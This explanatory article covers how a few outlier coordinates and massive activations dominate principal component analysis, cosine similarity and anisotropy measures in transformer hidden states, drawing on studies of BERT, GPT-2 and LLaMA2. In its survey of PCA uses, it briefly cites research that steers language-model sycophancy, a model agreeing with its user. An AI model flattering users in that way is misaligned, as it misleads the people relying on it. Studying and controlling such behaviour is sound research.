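# How outlier dimensions and massive activations distort principal component analysis of transformer representations

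## How can a few numbers dominate a principal component analysis?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. Researchers apply it to the numbers computed inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, hoping that the leading directions will correspond to something meaningful, such as a grammatical distinction or a habit of flattering the user. But in many transformers, a few coordinates, or a few tokens with enormous values, supply most of the variance. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance, then mostly reflects where those large values are.

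### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, it has one list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation vector. In LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries. Each position in the list is a dimension, or coordinate. A direction is more general because it can mix many coordinates in fixed proportions.

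Layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here the attention block (Attn) moves information between tokens, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token separately, and h′_ℓ is the hidden state after the attention output is added. The running sum is called the residual stream. It matters for PCA because when an early layer adds a huge number to a coordinate, that number stays there until a later layer cancels it.

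To compare two hidden states u and v, researchers often use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its numerator adds up the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, so one very large product can dominate the sum.

### What PCA computes, and why people use it on models

PCA starts by subtracting the mean hidden state from every token's hidden state, a step known as centring. The covariance matrix S then records how the coordinates vary. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. For any direction a of length 1, the variance of the data along a is aᵀSa. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal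 component analysis*, show in their review of the method, the solution is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and λ₁ is the variance along it. Dividing by the total variance, which is the sum of the diagonal of S, gives the PC1 share:

PC1 share = λ₁ / tr(S)

When the method works, a component is easy to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima apply it to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and corresponds to overall size, and the second accounts for 16.7% and corresponds to an aspect of shape.

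The case for using PCA on a neural network rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If the hypothesis holds, PCA is a natural tool because it finds directions without needing labels. Barez and colleagues trace this use to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. PCA is still commonly used this way. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) plots the residual stream on its principal components to find the point where two classes of input separate best. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts how many components it takes to reach a threshold such as 98% of the variance, and treats that count as the number of dimensions the model effectively uses. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic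 Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) looks for directions tied to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Its top ten components correspond to words of reasoning and agreement, but also to fragments of computer code with no clear link to sycophancy.

All of this assumes that the directions with the most variance are the most meaningful, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee because variance depends on scale. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 multiplies its variance by 10,000, which pulls PC1 towards that coordinate even though it carries the same information as before. When coordinates have different units, statisticians usually standardize them by dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation.

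Variance also doesn't track how much a model uses a signal. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It classified both correctly on new data and read both out of the same layer in the same way. Yet the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost none for the nonlinear one. The network had no unusually large values, so this gap between variance and use is a general weakness of PCA, and large values make it far worse.

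### Constant, variable and rare values

A coordinate can be "large" in several ways, and they affect PCA differently.

A coordinate with nearly the same large value at every token can make unrelated tokens look almost identical by cosine similarity. Suppose one of a model's 768 coordinates is always 100, and the other 767 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity of about 10,000 / (10,000 + 767), or 0.93. This doesn't affect PCA, because centring subtracts the 100 and leaves that coordinate with zero variance.

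If that coordinate instead varies across all tokens with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50, centring changes nothing. The coordinate has a variance of 2,500, against 767 for all the others together, so PC1 points along it and accounts for about 77% of the total variance. The average cosine similarity stays near zero because positive and negative products cancel, but this one coordinate largely determines the similarity of any given pair of tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) distinguishes between coordinates that shift the average similarity and those that drive its variation. Real coordinates often do both. In the final layer of the language model XLNet, the paper reports a coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084.

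A coordinate may also be near zero at almost every token and take a huge value at a few. Centring does not remove these outliers, even if the huge value is the same every time, because the mean stays close to zero and the affected tokens remain far from it. Jolliffe and Cadima note that PCA is inherently sensitive to outliers, and this is an extreme case.

### The variance of a rare, huge value

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let a coordinate equal A at a fraction p of tokens and 0 at the rest. Its mean is pA, and the mean of its square is pA². Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so

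variance = pA² − (pA)² = p(1 − p)A²

If a coordinate takes a large value at a small fraction p of tokens, its variance is roughly pA², where A is the gap between that value and the ordinary level. The variance is therefore proportional to how often the value occurs and to the square of the gap. A value 1,000 times the ordinary standard deviation, present at one token in 1,000, gives its coordinate about 1,000 times the ordinary variance. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is about a fifth of the total variance if the other coordinates have ordinary variance.

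The same formula works when the affected tokens have large values in several coordinates. If the vector **a**, with length A, contains these values, the covariance they produce is p(1 − p)**aa**ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so all of the extra variance lies in a single component along **a**.

LLaMA2-7B makes a good illustration. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran the model on 100 text sequences and found two coordinates whose largest values averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. At the more ordinary positions they checked, values had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. Assume that one token in 128 carries the two huge values, that both coordinates are zero at all other tokens, and that the remaining 4,094 coordinates are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then:

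- A² = 2,556.8² + 1,507.0² ≈ 8.81 million, so A is about 2,968.
- The variance along **a** is (1/128) × (127/128) × 8.81 million ≈ 68,280.
- The variance in all the other coordinates together is 4,094 × 0.25 ≈ 1,024.
- The PC1 share is 68,280 / (68,280 + 1,024) ≈ 98.5%.

PC1 is **a** scaled to length 1, with entries of 0.86 and −0.51 on the two coordinates. By the 98% rule for counting effective dimensions, this layer would have only one, although 4,094 other coordinates also vary.

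If one token in 2,048 is affected, the variance along **a** drops to about 4,300 and its share of the total to about 81%. The share falls below half only when fewer than about one token in 8,600 is affected.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. They leave out the first period or line break in the text, which also carries massive values in LLaMA2-7B and would add variance in the same two coordinates. They also ignore the correlations between real coordinates. Doubling the guessed standard deviation of ordinary values to 1.0 still leaves PC1 with 94% of the variance in the 128-token case, so the conclusion does not depend on that guess. Treating A as a constant is also reasonable, because the larger value had a standard deviation of 141.0 across the 100 sequences, only about 5% of its mean. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in another model, Qwen3-4B, the affected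 token's hidden state keeps nearly the same size and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

Measurements on real activations match the formula fairly well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, computed PC1's share of the variance in centred hidden states from the middle layers of several models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that share was 96.7%, but it fell to 3.9% when they left out the first token of each text and refitted PCA.

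The researchers also measured one layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, at different text lengths. The PC1 share was 87.6% with 128-token texts, 66.6% with 512 tokens and 33.0% with 2,049. If each text contains a fixed number of affected tokens, the formula predicts that making texts four times longer should cut the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance by a factor of about four. Their percentages give ratios of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, which fall by factors of 3.5 and 4.0. The test is imperfect because the researchers assembled the longest texts differently, by joining passages together. Still, it shows that the PC1 share depends on text length as well as the model, so a reported share is incomplete without both.

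### Two meanings of anisotropy

Papers on this subject often describe hidden states as anisotropic, meaning that they are concentrated much more along some directions than others. The term is used for two different measurements.

Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 definition of anisotropy, which Timkey and van Schijndel adopt, is the expected cosine similarity between the representations of two randomly chosen tokens. A value near 0 means that the representations point in many different directions, and a value near 1 means that they lie in a narrow cone.

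Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use a definition based on singular values. They stack the hidden states into a matrix X, one row per token, and compute

p₁ = σ₁² / ‖X‖_F²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of X and ‖X‖_F² is the sum of all its squared entries. This resembles the PC1 share, except that nobody has subtracted the mean. Jolliffe and Cadima call the corresponding analysis uncentred PCA.

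The definitions can give completely different results. In the LLaMA2-7B illustration, p₁ is about 98.5%, which indicates that the space is almost a single line. But if ordinary tokens vary independently around zero, the mean cosine similarity is close to 0, which indicates nothing unusual, because only one random pair in 16,384 consists of two affected tokens. The table shows how each kind of large coordinate affects the measures, assuming that the remaining coordinates behave like independent noise around zero.

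| Large coordinate | Mean cosine similarity | p₁, uncentred | PC1 share, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same large value at every token | High | High | No effect |
| High variance around zero at every token | Near 0 | High | High |
| Huge value at a few tokens only | Near 0 | High | High |

Readers can therefore infer little about PCA from a report that a model is "highly anisotropic" unless they know which quantity the researchers computed and whether the researchers centred the data.

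### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel use "rogue dimension" for a coordinate with a mean far from zero and disproportionately high variance, so that it dominates similarity measures. Other authors use "outlier dimension", which also describes a whole coordinate across all tokens.

A massive activation is a single number at one token and one coordinate. Sun and colleagues loosely define it as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. LLaMA2-7B has at most four in a text, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Sun and colleagues also checked whether massive activations occur in the already known "outlier features", which are coordinates with values above 6 at many tokens and in many layers. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, using a criterion that Tim Dettmers and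 colleagues published in 2022, and none coincided with the coordinates that hold massive activations.

That result distinguishes massive activations from outlier features in Dettmers's sense, but not from rogue dimensions, which are defined using averages over tokens. In the illustration above, the coordinate with the value 2,556.8 has a mean of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 225, compared with 0.5 for its neighbours. By those two statistics it is a rogue dimension, even though it is zero at 127 of the 128 tokens. A researcher who looks only at means and variances cannot tell it from a coordinate that is high throughout the text, but plotting the values token by token shows the difference.

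## Is anisotropy a property of the whole space or of a few dimensions?

### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied how much a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. He compared ELMo, a recurrent network, and two 12-layer transformers, BERT and GPT-2. His input sentences came from the SemEval text-similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, where the same words recur in different sentences. He kept only words that appeared in at least five contexts.

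Ethayarajh found that the vectors of randomly chosen words were surprisingly similar. In GPT-2, their mean cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic in higher layers, though BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than the one before it. Ethayarajh took these averages to mean that the vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. He suggested that this was inherent to representing words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

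In an anisotropic space, a raw similarity score means little. If two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.95 while random words average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from his same-word similarities. He also computed the share of variance in one word's occurrences that lay along their first principal component, then subtracted the same share for a random assortment of words. His formula doesn't centre the data, so strictly this share is the uncentred p₁, not the PC1 share.

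For many words the raw share was below the baseline, so one direction accounted for more of the variation across all words than across the occurrences of a single word. Subtracting the baseline left an average share of less than 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that a fixed vector per word would be a poor replacement for contextual ones. But both baselines depend on what makes random words similar, and if that is a few outlier dimensions, those dimensions also affect the corrected figures.

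### Splitting cosine similarity by dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel looked for those coordinates. The formula for cosine similarity splits exactly into one term per coordinate:

CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging this term over many random pairs gives the contribution of coordinate i to Ethayarajh's measure. If all 768 coordinates contribute about equally, anisotropy is a property of the whole space. The researchers ran an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia, in 128-token inputs, through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and XLNet, and drew 500,000 random pairs. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

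The table shows some of their results. The last column is the squared correlation, r², between the pairs' cosine similarities before and after removing the top contributor. A value near 1 means that the remaining coordinates still determine which pairs look similar.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine similarity | Share from the top dimension | r² without that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
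| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |

In XLNet's layer 11, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for over 99% of the expected similarity. In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, removing a single coordinate almost completely changes which pairs count as similar. Early layers behave much more like Word2Vec, with r² above 0.99 at the input layer of every model except RoBERTa.

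Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the five dimensions that contributed most to mean cosine similarity. The mean was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. In parts of GPT-2 and XLNet, occurrences of the same word had looked no more alike than random words, but they were clearly more alike once these dimensions were removed. Ethayarajh's conclusion that upper layers are extremely context-specific therefore came largely from a few dimensions.

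From this they concluded that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to outlier dimensions and not a global property of the space. That is slightly too strong, because the cone does exist, although it lies along one or a few axes. A mean similarity of up to 0.25 is also still well above zero, so some anisotropy remains in the other coordinates. For these four models, though, most of the effect comes from very few dimensions.

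### What mean cosine similarity leaves out

Suppose a coordinate has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and two tokens are independent draws. Ignoring differences in vector length, the product of their values on that coordinate has

mean = μ²

variance = σ⁴ + 2μ²σ²

The average similarity depends only on the coordinate's mean, so it does not reveal a high-variance coordinate centred on zero. The variation in similarity across pairs depends on both the mean and the variance.

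In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate is responsible for 76% of the average similarity but has only a modest influence on which pairs look similar, since r² stays at 0.819 without it. Removing the top three coordinates lowers r² to 0.232. (The published tables give identical values for three and five removed dimensions in every transformer layer, so one of those columns is probably wrong.) The test could also leave a high-variance coordinate centred on zero in the data throughout, because Timkey and van Schijndel ranked coordinates by their average contribution.

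Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, objected more broadly to using average cosine similarity as a measure of isotropy. In mathematics, a distribution is isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, whatever its mean. But subtracting the mean from every vector brings the average cosine similarity close to zero without changing the spread of the points. The researchers listed six properties that a measure of isotropy should have, and in their tests average cosine similarity had only one of them, invariance under rotation.

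Their replacement, IsoScore, starts with PCA and compares the variances λ₁, …, λ_n along the n components. Its several steps simplify to

k = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Here k is an effective number of dimensions. It equals n when all the variances are equal and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. A single large component can make k small, because k cannot exceed 1 / (PC1 share)². If PC1 has 30% of the variance, k is at most about 11, and in a 768-dimensional model IsoScore is at most about 0.013. A low IsoScore can therefore result from one dominant component even when the other 767 have equal variance.

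On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, IsoScore was below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It did not fall significantly from early to late layers, unlike isotropy measured by cosine similarity. Rudman and colleagues also pointed out that uneven variance doesn't imply a narrow cone, since a cloud of points can stretch in both directions from the origin.

They found lower cosine similarities than earlier studies had, and thought sampling noise was the likely reason, since some of those studies used as few as 1,000 pairs. That explanation is weak because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still found an average of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer. The objection to the measure itself is much stronger.

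### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An early explanation attributed anisotropy to word frequency. During training, a language model learns to lower the scores of tokens that do not come next. Rare tokens almost never come next, so training repeatedly pushes their vectors in a similar direction. On this account, anisotropy follows from the vocabulary and the training objective, and a model without rare tokens should show little of it.

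*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested that prediction on models that read characters or bytes. All of them had high mean cosine similarity in at least one layer, and it seemed even higher in those that also predicted characters or bytes. Speech transformers had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among image models, MiT seemed isotropic and ViT had low values throughout, but others had higher values. Most convolutional image networks, which do not depend on attention, were isotropic.

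The researchers then examined attention. In a transformer, each token produces a query and a key, and the product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. The researchers took an untrained block with BERT's initial settings and added the same vector to every input. As they lengthened this vector, attention became sharper, meaning that it concentrated on fewer tokens. In saved checkpoints from a BERT model's training, attention also sharpened as the average queries and keys drifted along parallel or opposite directions. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps to produce it. The evidence fits this explanation, but the checkpoints come from a single training run and don't establish which change causes the other.

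In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training adjusts their final normalization step towards isotropy. They also found that the anisotropic models did not develop as earlier theories predicted. Together with MiT, these results show that anisotropy is common in transformers but not necessary. It is also not exclusive to them, since Ethayarajh had already found it in ELMo.

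*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer account that also involves token frequency, but in a different way. They followed input vectors across training checkpoints and found that those of frequent tokens moved less around their average position. The correlation between log frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, but weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model. They also extracted leading directions from the activations during training and compared them with the gradients, which the optimizer uses to change the weights. These directions captured much more of the gradients' size and unevenness than an equal number of control directions. On this view, training keeps amplifying directions that are already prominent. They allow that this may be useful, because a model that concentrates on fewer directions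 may generalize better.

### Are rogue dimensions noise?

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity or PCA may matter little to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate to zero in one layer at a time, across the last four layers of each model, and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where these rogue dimensions often mattered more than an average coordinate, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

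A coordinate can have a huge value with little effect on predictions if it raises the score, or logit, of every possible next token by about the same amount. The model converts logits to probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing such a coordinate is therefore harmless, although this explanation is a conjecture for GPT-2 and XLNet.

Many of the coordinates had distinctive values at full stops or at the first position, a pattern that is also relevant to massive activations.

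In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) got results that look contradictory. They looked for extreme values in the parameters of layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. In BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381 had extreme values in layer after layer. Zeroing the scales and offsets of both throughout the model changed only 48 of about 110 million parameters, but raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing those of two random coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing the extreme coordinates raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

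Much of the conflict comes from how many layers each team changed. Kovaleva and colleagues saw little disruption when they zeroed the two BERT coordinates in only the last layer. Zeroing them in the last two layers gave a loss of 2.67, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. A coordinate can therefore matter a lot to later layers but hardly at all to the final prediction. The model type matters too. In a large version of GPT-2, zeroing one outlier in every layer raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six multiplied perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by more than 300.

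The same study also suggests that the rest of BERT's network relies on these two coordinates but can largely learn to do without them. Disabling both after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, lowered BERT's score by 27.9 points on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

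#### Links to token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the damage from removing outlier dimensions and looked for its source. In BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the hidden state on the outlier coordinates correlated with the token's frequency in the training data. For BERT's coordinate 381, this correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most harm. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in early layers, but removal did the most harm to word prediction in late ones. In an example from layer 10, removing both coordinates also erased the vertical stripes in BERT's attention maps, which appear when many tokens attend to the same special token or punctuation mark.

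Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in a vision transformer but none in wav2vec, a speech model. Yet Godey and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0 and other speech models. The definitions differ, since Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it does unusual harm. Even so, the two results give reason to doubt that a few damaging coordinates cause every case of anisotropy.

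Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of larger, more recent models. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Eight models had between 4 and 38 such coordinates each, out of several thousand. Zeroing them cut next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14b, while zeroing as many random coordinates changed it by no more than 0.1 points. These results are compatible with the weak last-layer effects reported in 2021 by Timkey and van Schijndel, who removed one coordinate at a time and tested different models.

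When the researchers then kept only the outliers, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. The outliers raise the scores of common words by roughly the same amount in every context. Even where the full model correctly predicts "States", they raise the score of "the" by about 5 logits, and the other coordinates have to outweigh that. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outliers barely changed accuracy. In Stable-12b, removing them reduced accuracy a lot, but the outliers did not clearly favour common words.

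Puccetti and colleagues had seen the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted *more* common words without its outliers. The two studies differ in model type, layers and how they select outliers, so they may well describe different mechanisms. Pythia-12b also complicates the dispute over whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers. It is the largest Pythia model and has 36 outlier dimensions in its last layer, so finding that the large Pythia models are isotropic doesn't mean that all their dimensions behave alike.

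#### Storing the answer to a task

Fine-tuning can also make an outlier dimension encode information about the task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, trained eight models on five two-way classification tasks. For each, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and tried to classify sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this coordinate alone was almost as accurate as the whole model, averaging 79.7% against 81.9%. In BERT the average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa from 88.2% to 71.2%. Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on one task but dropped to 47.7% on another, no better than guessing.

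This shows that high-variance coordinates are not always useless, but it is weaker evidence of what they encode before fine-tuning. Training on a two-way task may make a coordinate that was already prominent encode the answer. The study found that the same outliers tended to persist through fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. It also found that other coordinates could predict the answer. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier nearly matched the full model on a task where the largest did poorly.

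"Noise" is thus a poor description of rogue dimensions as a class. Some affect attention, some favour common words, and some have hardly any effect on the output of the layer where they are largest. A researcher can't tell from a dimension's size alone which of these to expect.

### Why single coordinates?

It is odd that the large values fall on individual coordinates, because a transformer layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices that can mix the coordinates in any way. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give essentially the same model with different coordinates. A strong signal should therefore be spread over many coordinates.

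Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters whose activations have 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values are extreme and should be about 3 if signals point in arbitrary directions. The trained model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same activations were randomly rotated.

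They then tested the possible causes in turn:

- **Layer normalization** treats coordinates individually. A version without that property left the extreme values in place, or made them slightly more extreme.
- **Limited numerical precision** might reward keeping large and small signals on separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream performed as well as the original. In those models, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

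That left Adam, the standard optimizer for training transformers. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so it depends on the choice of coordinates even though the model itself does not. The authors call this conclusion provisional. They reached it by elimination and did not try replacing Adam with an optimizer that treats all directions alike, so some unidentified mechanism could still be responsible.

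Adam may be why PC1 often lies almost along a single coordinate, but that doesn't explain why PC1 has such a large share of the variance, because rotating the data leaves the variance along each component unchanged. Kurtosis can't show whether one direction dominates, since a dominant direction spread over all 1,280 coordinates would also give a value near 3, and PCA would still rank it first.

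## Where does the dominant component in large language models come from, and what does it encode?

In most language models examined since 2024, PC1 of the middle layers comes from massive activations at a few tokens. This origin explains why PC1 carries almost no information about the text, even though deleting it can severely degrade the model's performance.

### Where massive activations sit

In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, a single layer creates the massive activations, and the residual stream carries them forward. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2. They stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, then shrink in the last layers. In LLaMA2-13B they first appear in layer 4.

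Their coordinates are fixed for each model, whatever the input. LLaMA2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and Mixtral-8x7B in 2070 and 3398, where the largest value is about 7,100 against a median of 0.3. The affected tokens differ more from model to model:

- **The first token only:** GPT-2, MPT and LLaMA2-13B.
- **The first token and the first full stop or line break:** LLaMA2-7B.
- **The first token, punctuation, and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of":** LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

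Massive activations hardly change from one text to the next, so they can't carry much information about any particular text. Across 100 sequences, the one with the largest magnitude in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of only 14.6, or about 1% of the mean.

### A constant that the model depends on

Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero changed at most four numbers per text but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the roughly 40% expected from guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

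Setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity unchanged at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern. Zeroing the activations raised its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their averages left it at 4.88. The model therefore depends on these values but not on their small variations, so they act like a bias term, a learned constant. This finding doesn't apply to the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues, which lie in other coordinates.

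Sun and colleagues suggest three reasons why the constants appear where they do. Every later token can attend to the first one, so it is always available. Punctuation carries little meaning, so overwriting it loses little. The early layers may also need to pass on a token's meaning before a later layer overwrites it. These guesses are plausible, but the zeroing experiment doesn't test them.

The constant seems to act mainly through attention. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the affected tokens starting at layer 3, the first layer that receives massive activations. The product of a query and a key tends to be negative when both come from ordinary tokens, but slightly positive when the key comes from an affected token, so the affected tokens receive most of the attention after the softmax. A token that attracts much of the attention but carries little meaning is called an attention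 sink. Sinks may let an attention head do almost nothing, because the value vector that a head copies from a sink is often close to zero.

Sun and colleagues also trained models with extra learned keys and values in their attention layers to serve as explicit biases. These models did not develop massive activations, which supports the idea that ordinary models create them as a substitute for such biases.

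### From one long vector to one dominant direction

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long vector at one token must produce a dominant singular value. Let **x**₀ be the hidden state of the first token in a text, and **x**ᵢ the hidden states of the others. Define

M = ‖**x**₀‖²

R = Σ ‖**x**ᵢ‖²

α = (1/R) Σ ‖**x**ᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ

where the sums run over all tokens except the first, and θᵢ is the angle between **x**ᵢ and **x**₀. The quantity α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. The theorem states that

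σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest sum of squared projections onto any single direction is σ₁². Projecting onto the direction of **x**₀ gives M from the first token plus αR from the others, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower bound on the uncentred share:

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

If the first token's squared length is ten times that of all the others combined, p₁ is at least 10/11, or 91%, even when every other token is perpendicular to it. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, this bound almost equalled the measured value. The alignment term αR was small compared with M, so the first token's length accounted for nearly all of p₁.

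The theorem concerns uncentred activations, so it doesn't apply directly to PCA, but a centred version is easy to derive. In a text of T tokens, let D be the distance from **x**₀ to the mean of the other tokens, and let W be the sum of the other tokens' squared distances from that mean. Projecting the centred data onto the line between **x**₀ and that mean gives

PC1 share ≥ (1 − 1/T)D² / [(1 − 1/T)D² + W]

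The first token's effect on PCA depends on its distance from the other tokens, not on the length of its vector. When the other tokens lack the massive values, D² is close to M and the two versions nearly agree.

### Which layers create it, and do sinks follow?

To test the causal link, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first MLP in LLaMA3-8B adds to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker at the start of the input. They left the attention output alone. Three things changed:

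- The BOS vector stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of becoming about 100 times as long.
- The entropy of the singular values, which approaches zero when one direction dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.
- The share of attention heads that gave the BOS token at least 30% of their attention fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero.

Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up massive activations in more than one stage, and the dominant direction disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

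A proof and an experiment together give strong evidence that massive activations produce the dominant direction. The evidence that they cause attention sinks is weaker. In some models, sinks persisted after the dominant direction disappeared. Layer-to-layer changes in the BOS vector's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. The intervention also removed the MLP's whole contribution to the BOS token, including its ordinary-sized values. Clipping only the largest values in Pythia-410M generally weakened the sinks, but less predictably than it raised the entropy.

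OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have massive activations at the first token, even though each of their attention heads has a learned score that lets it attend to no token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect this happens because the score has no value vector attached, so it can't supply a constant output. That would fit the training experiment by Sun and colleagues, who added values as well as keys.

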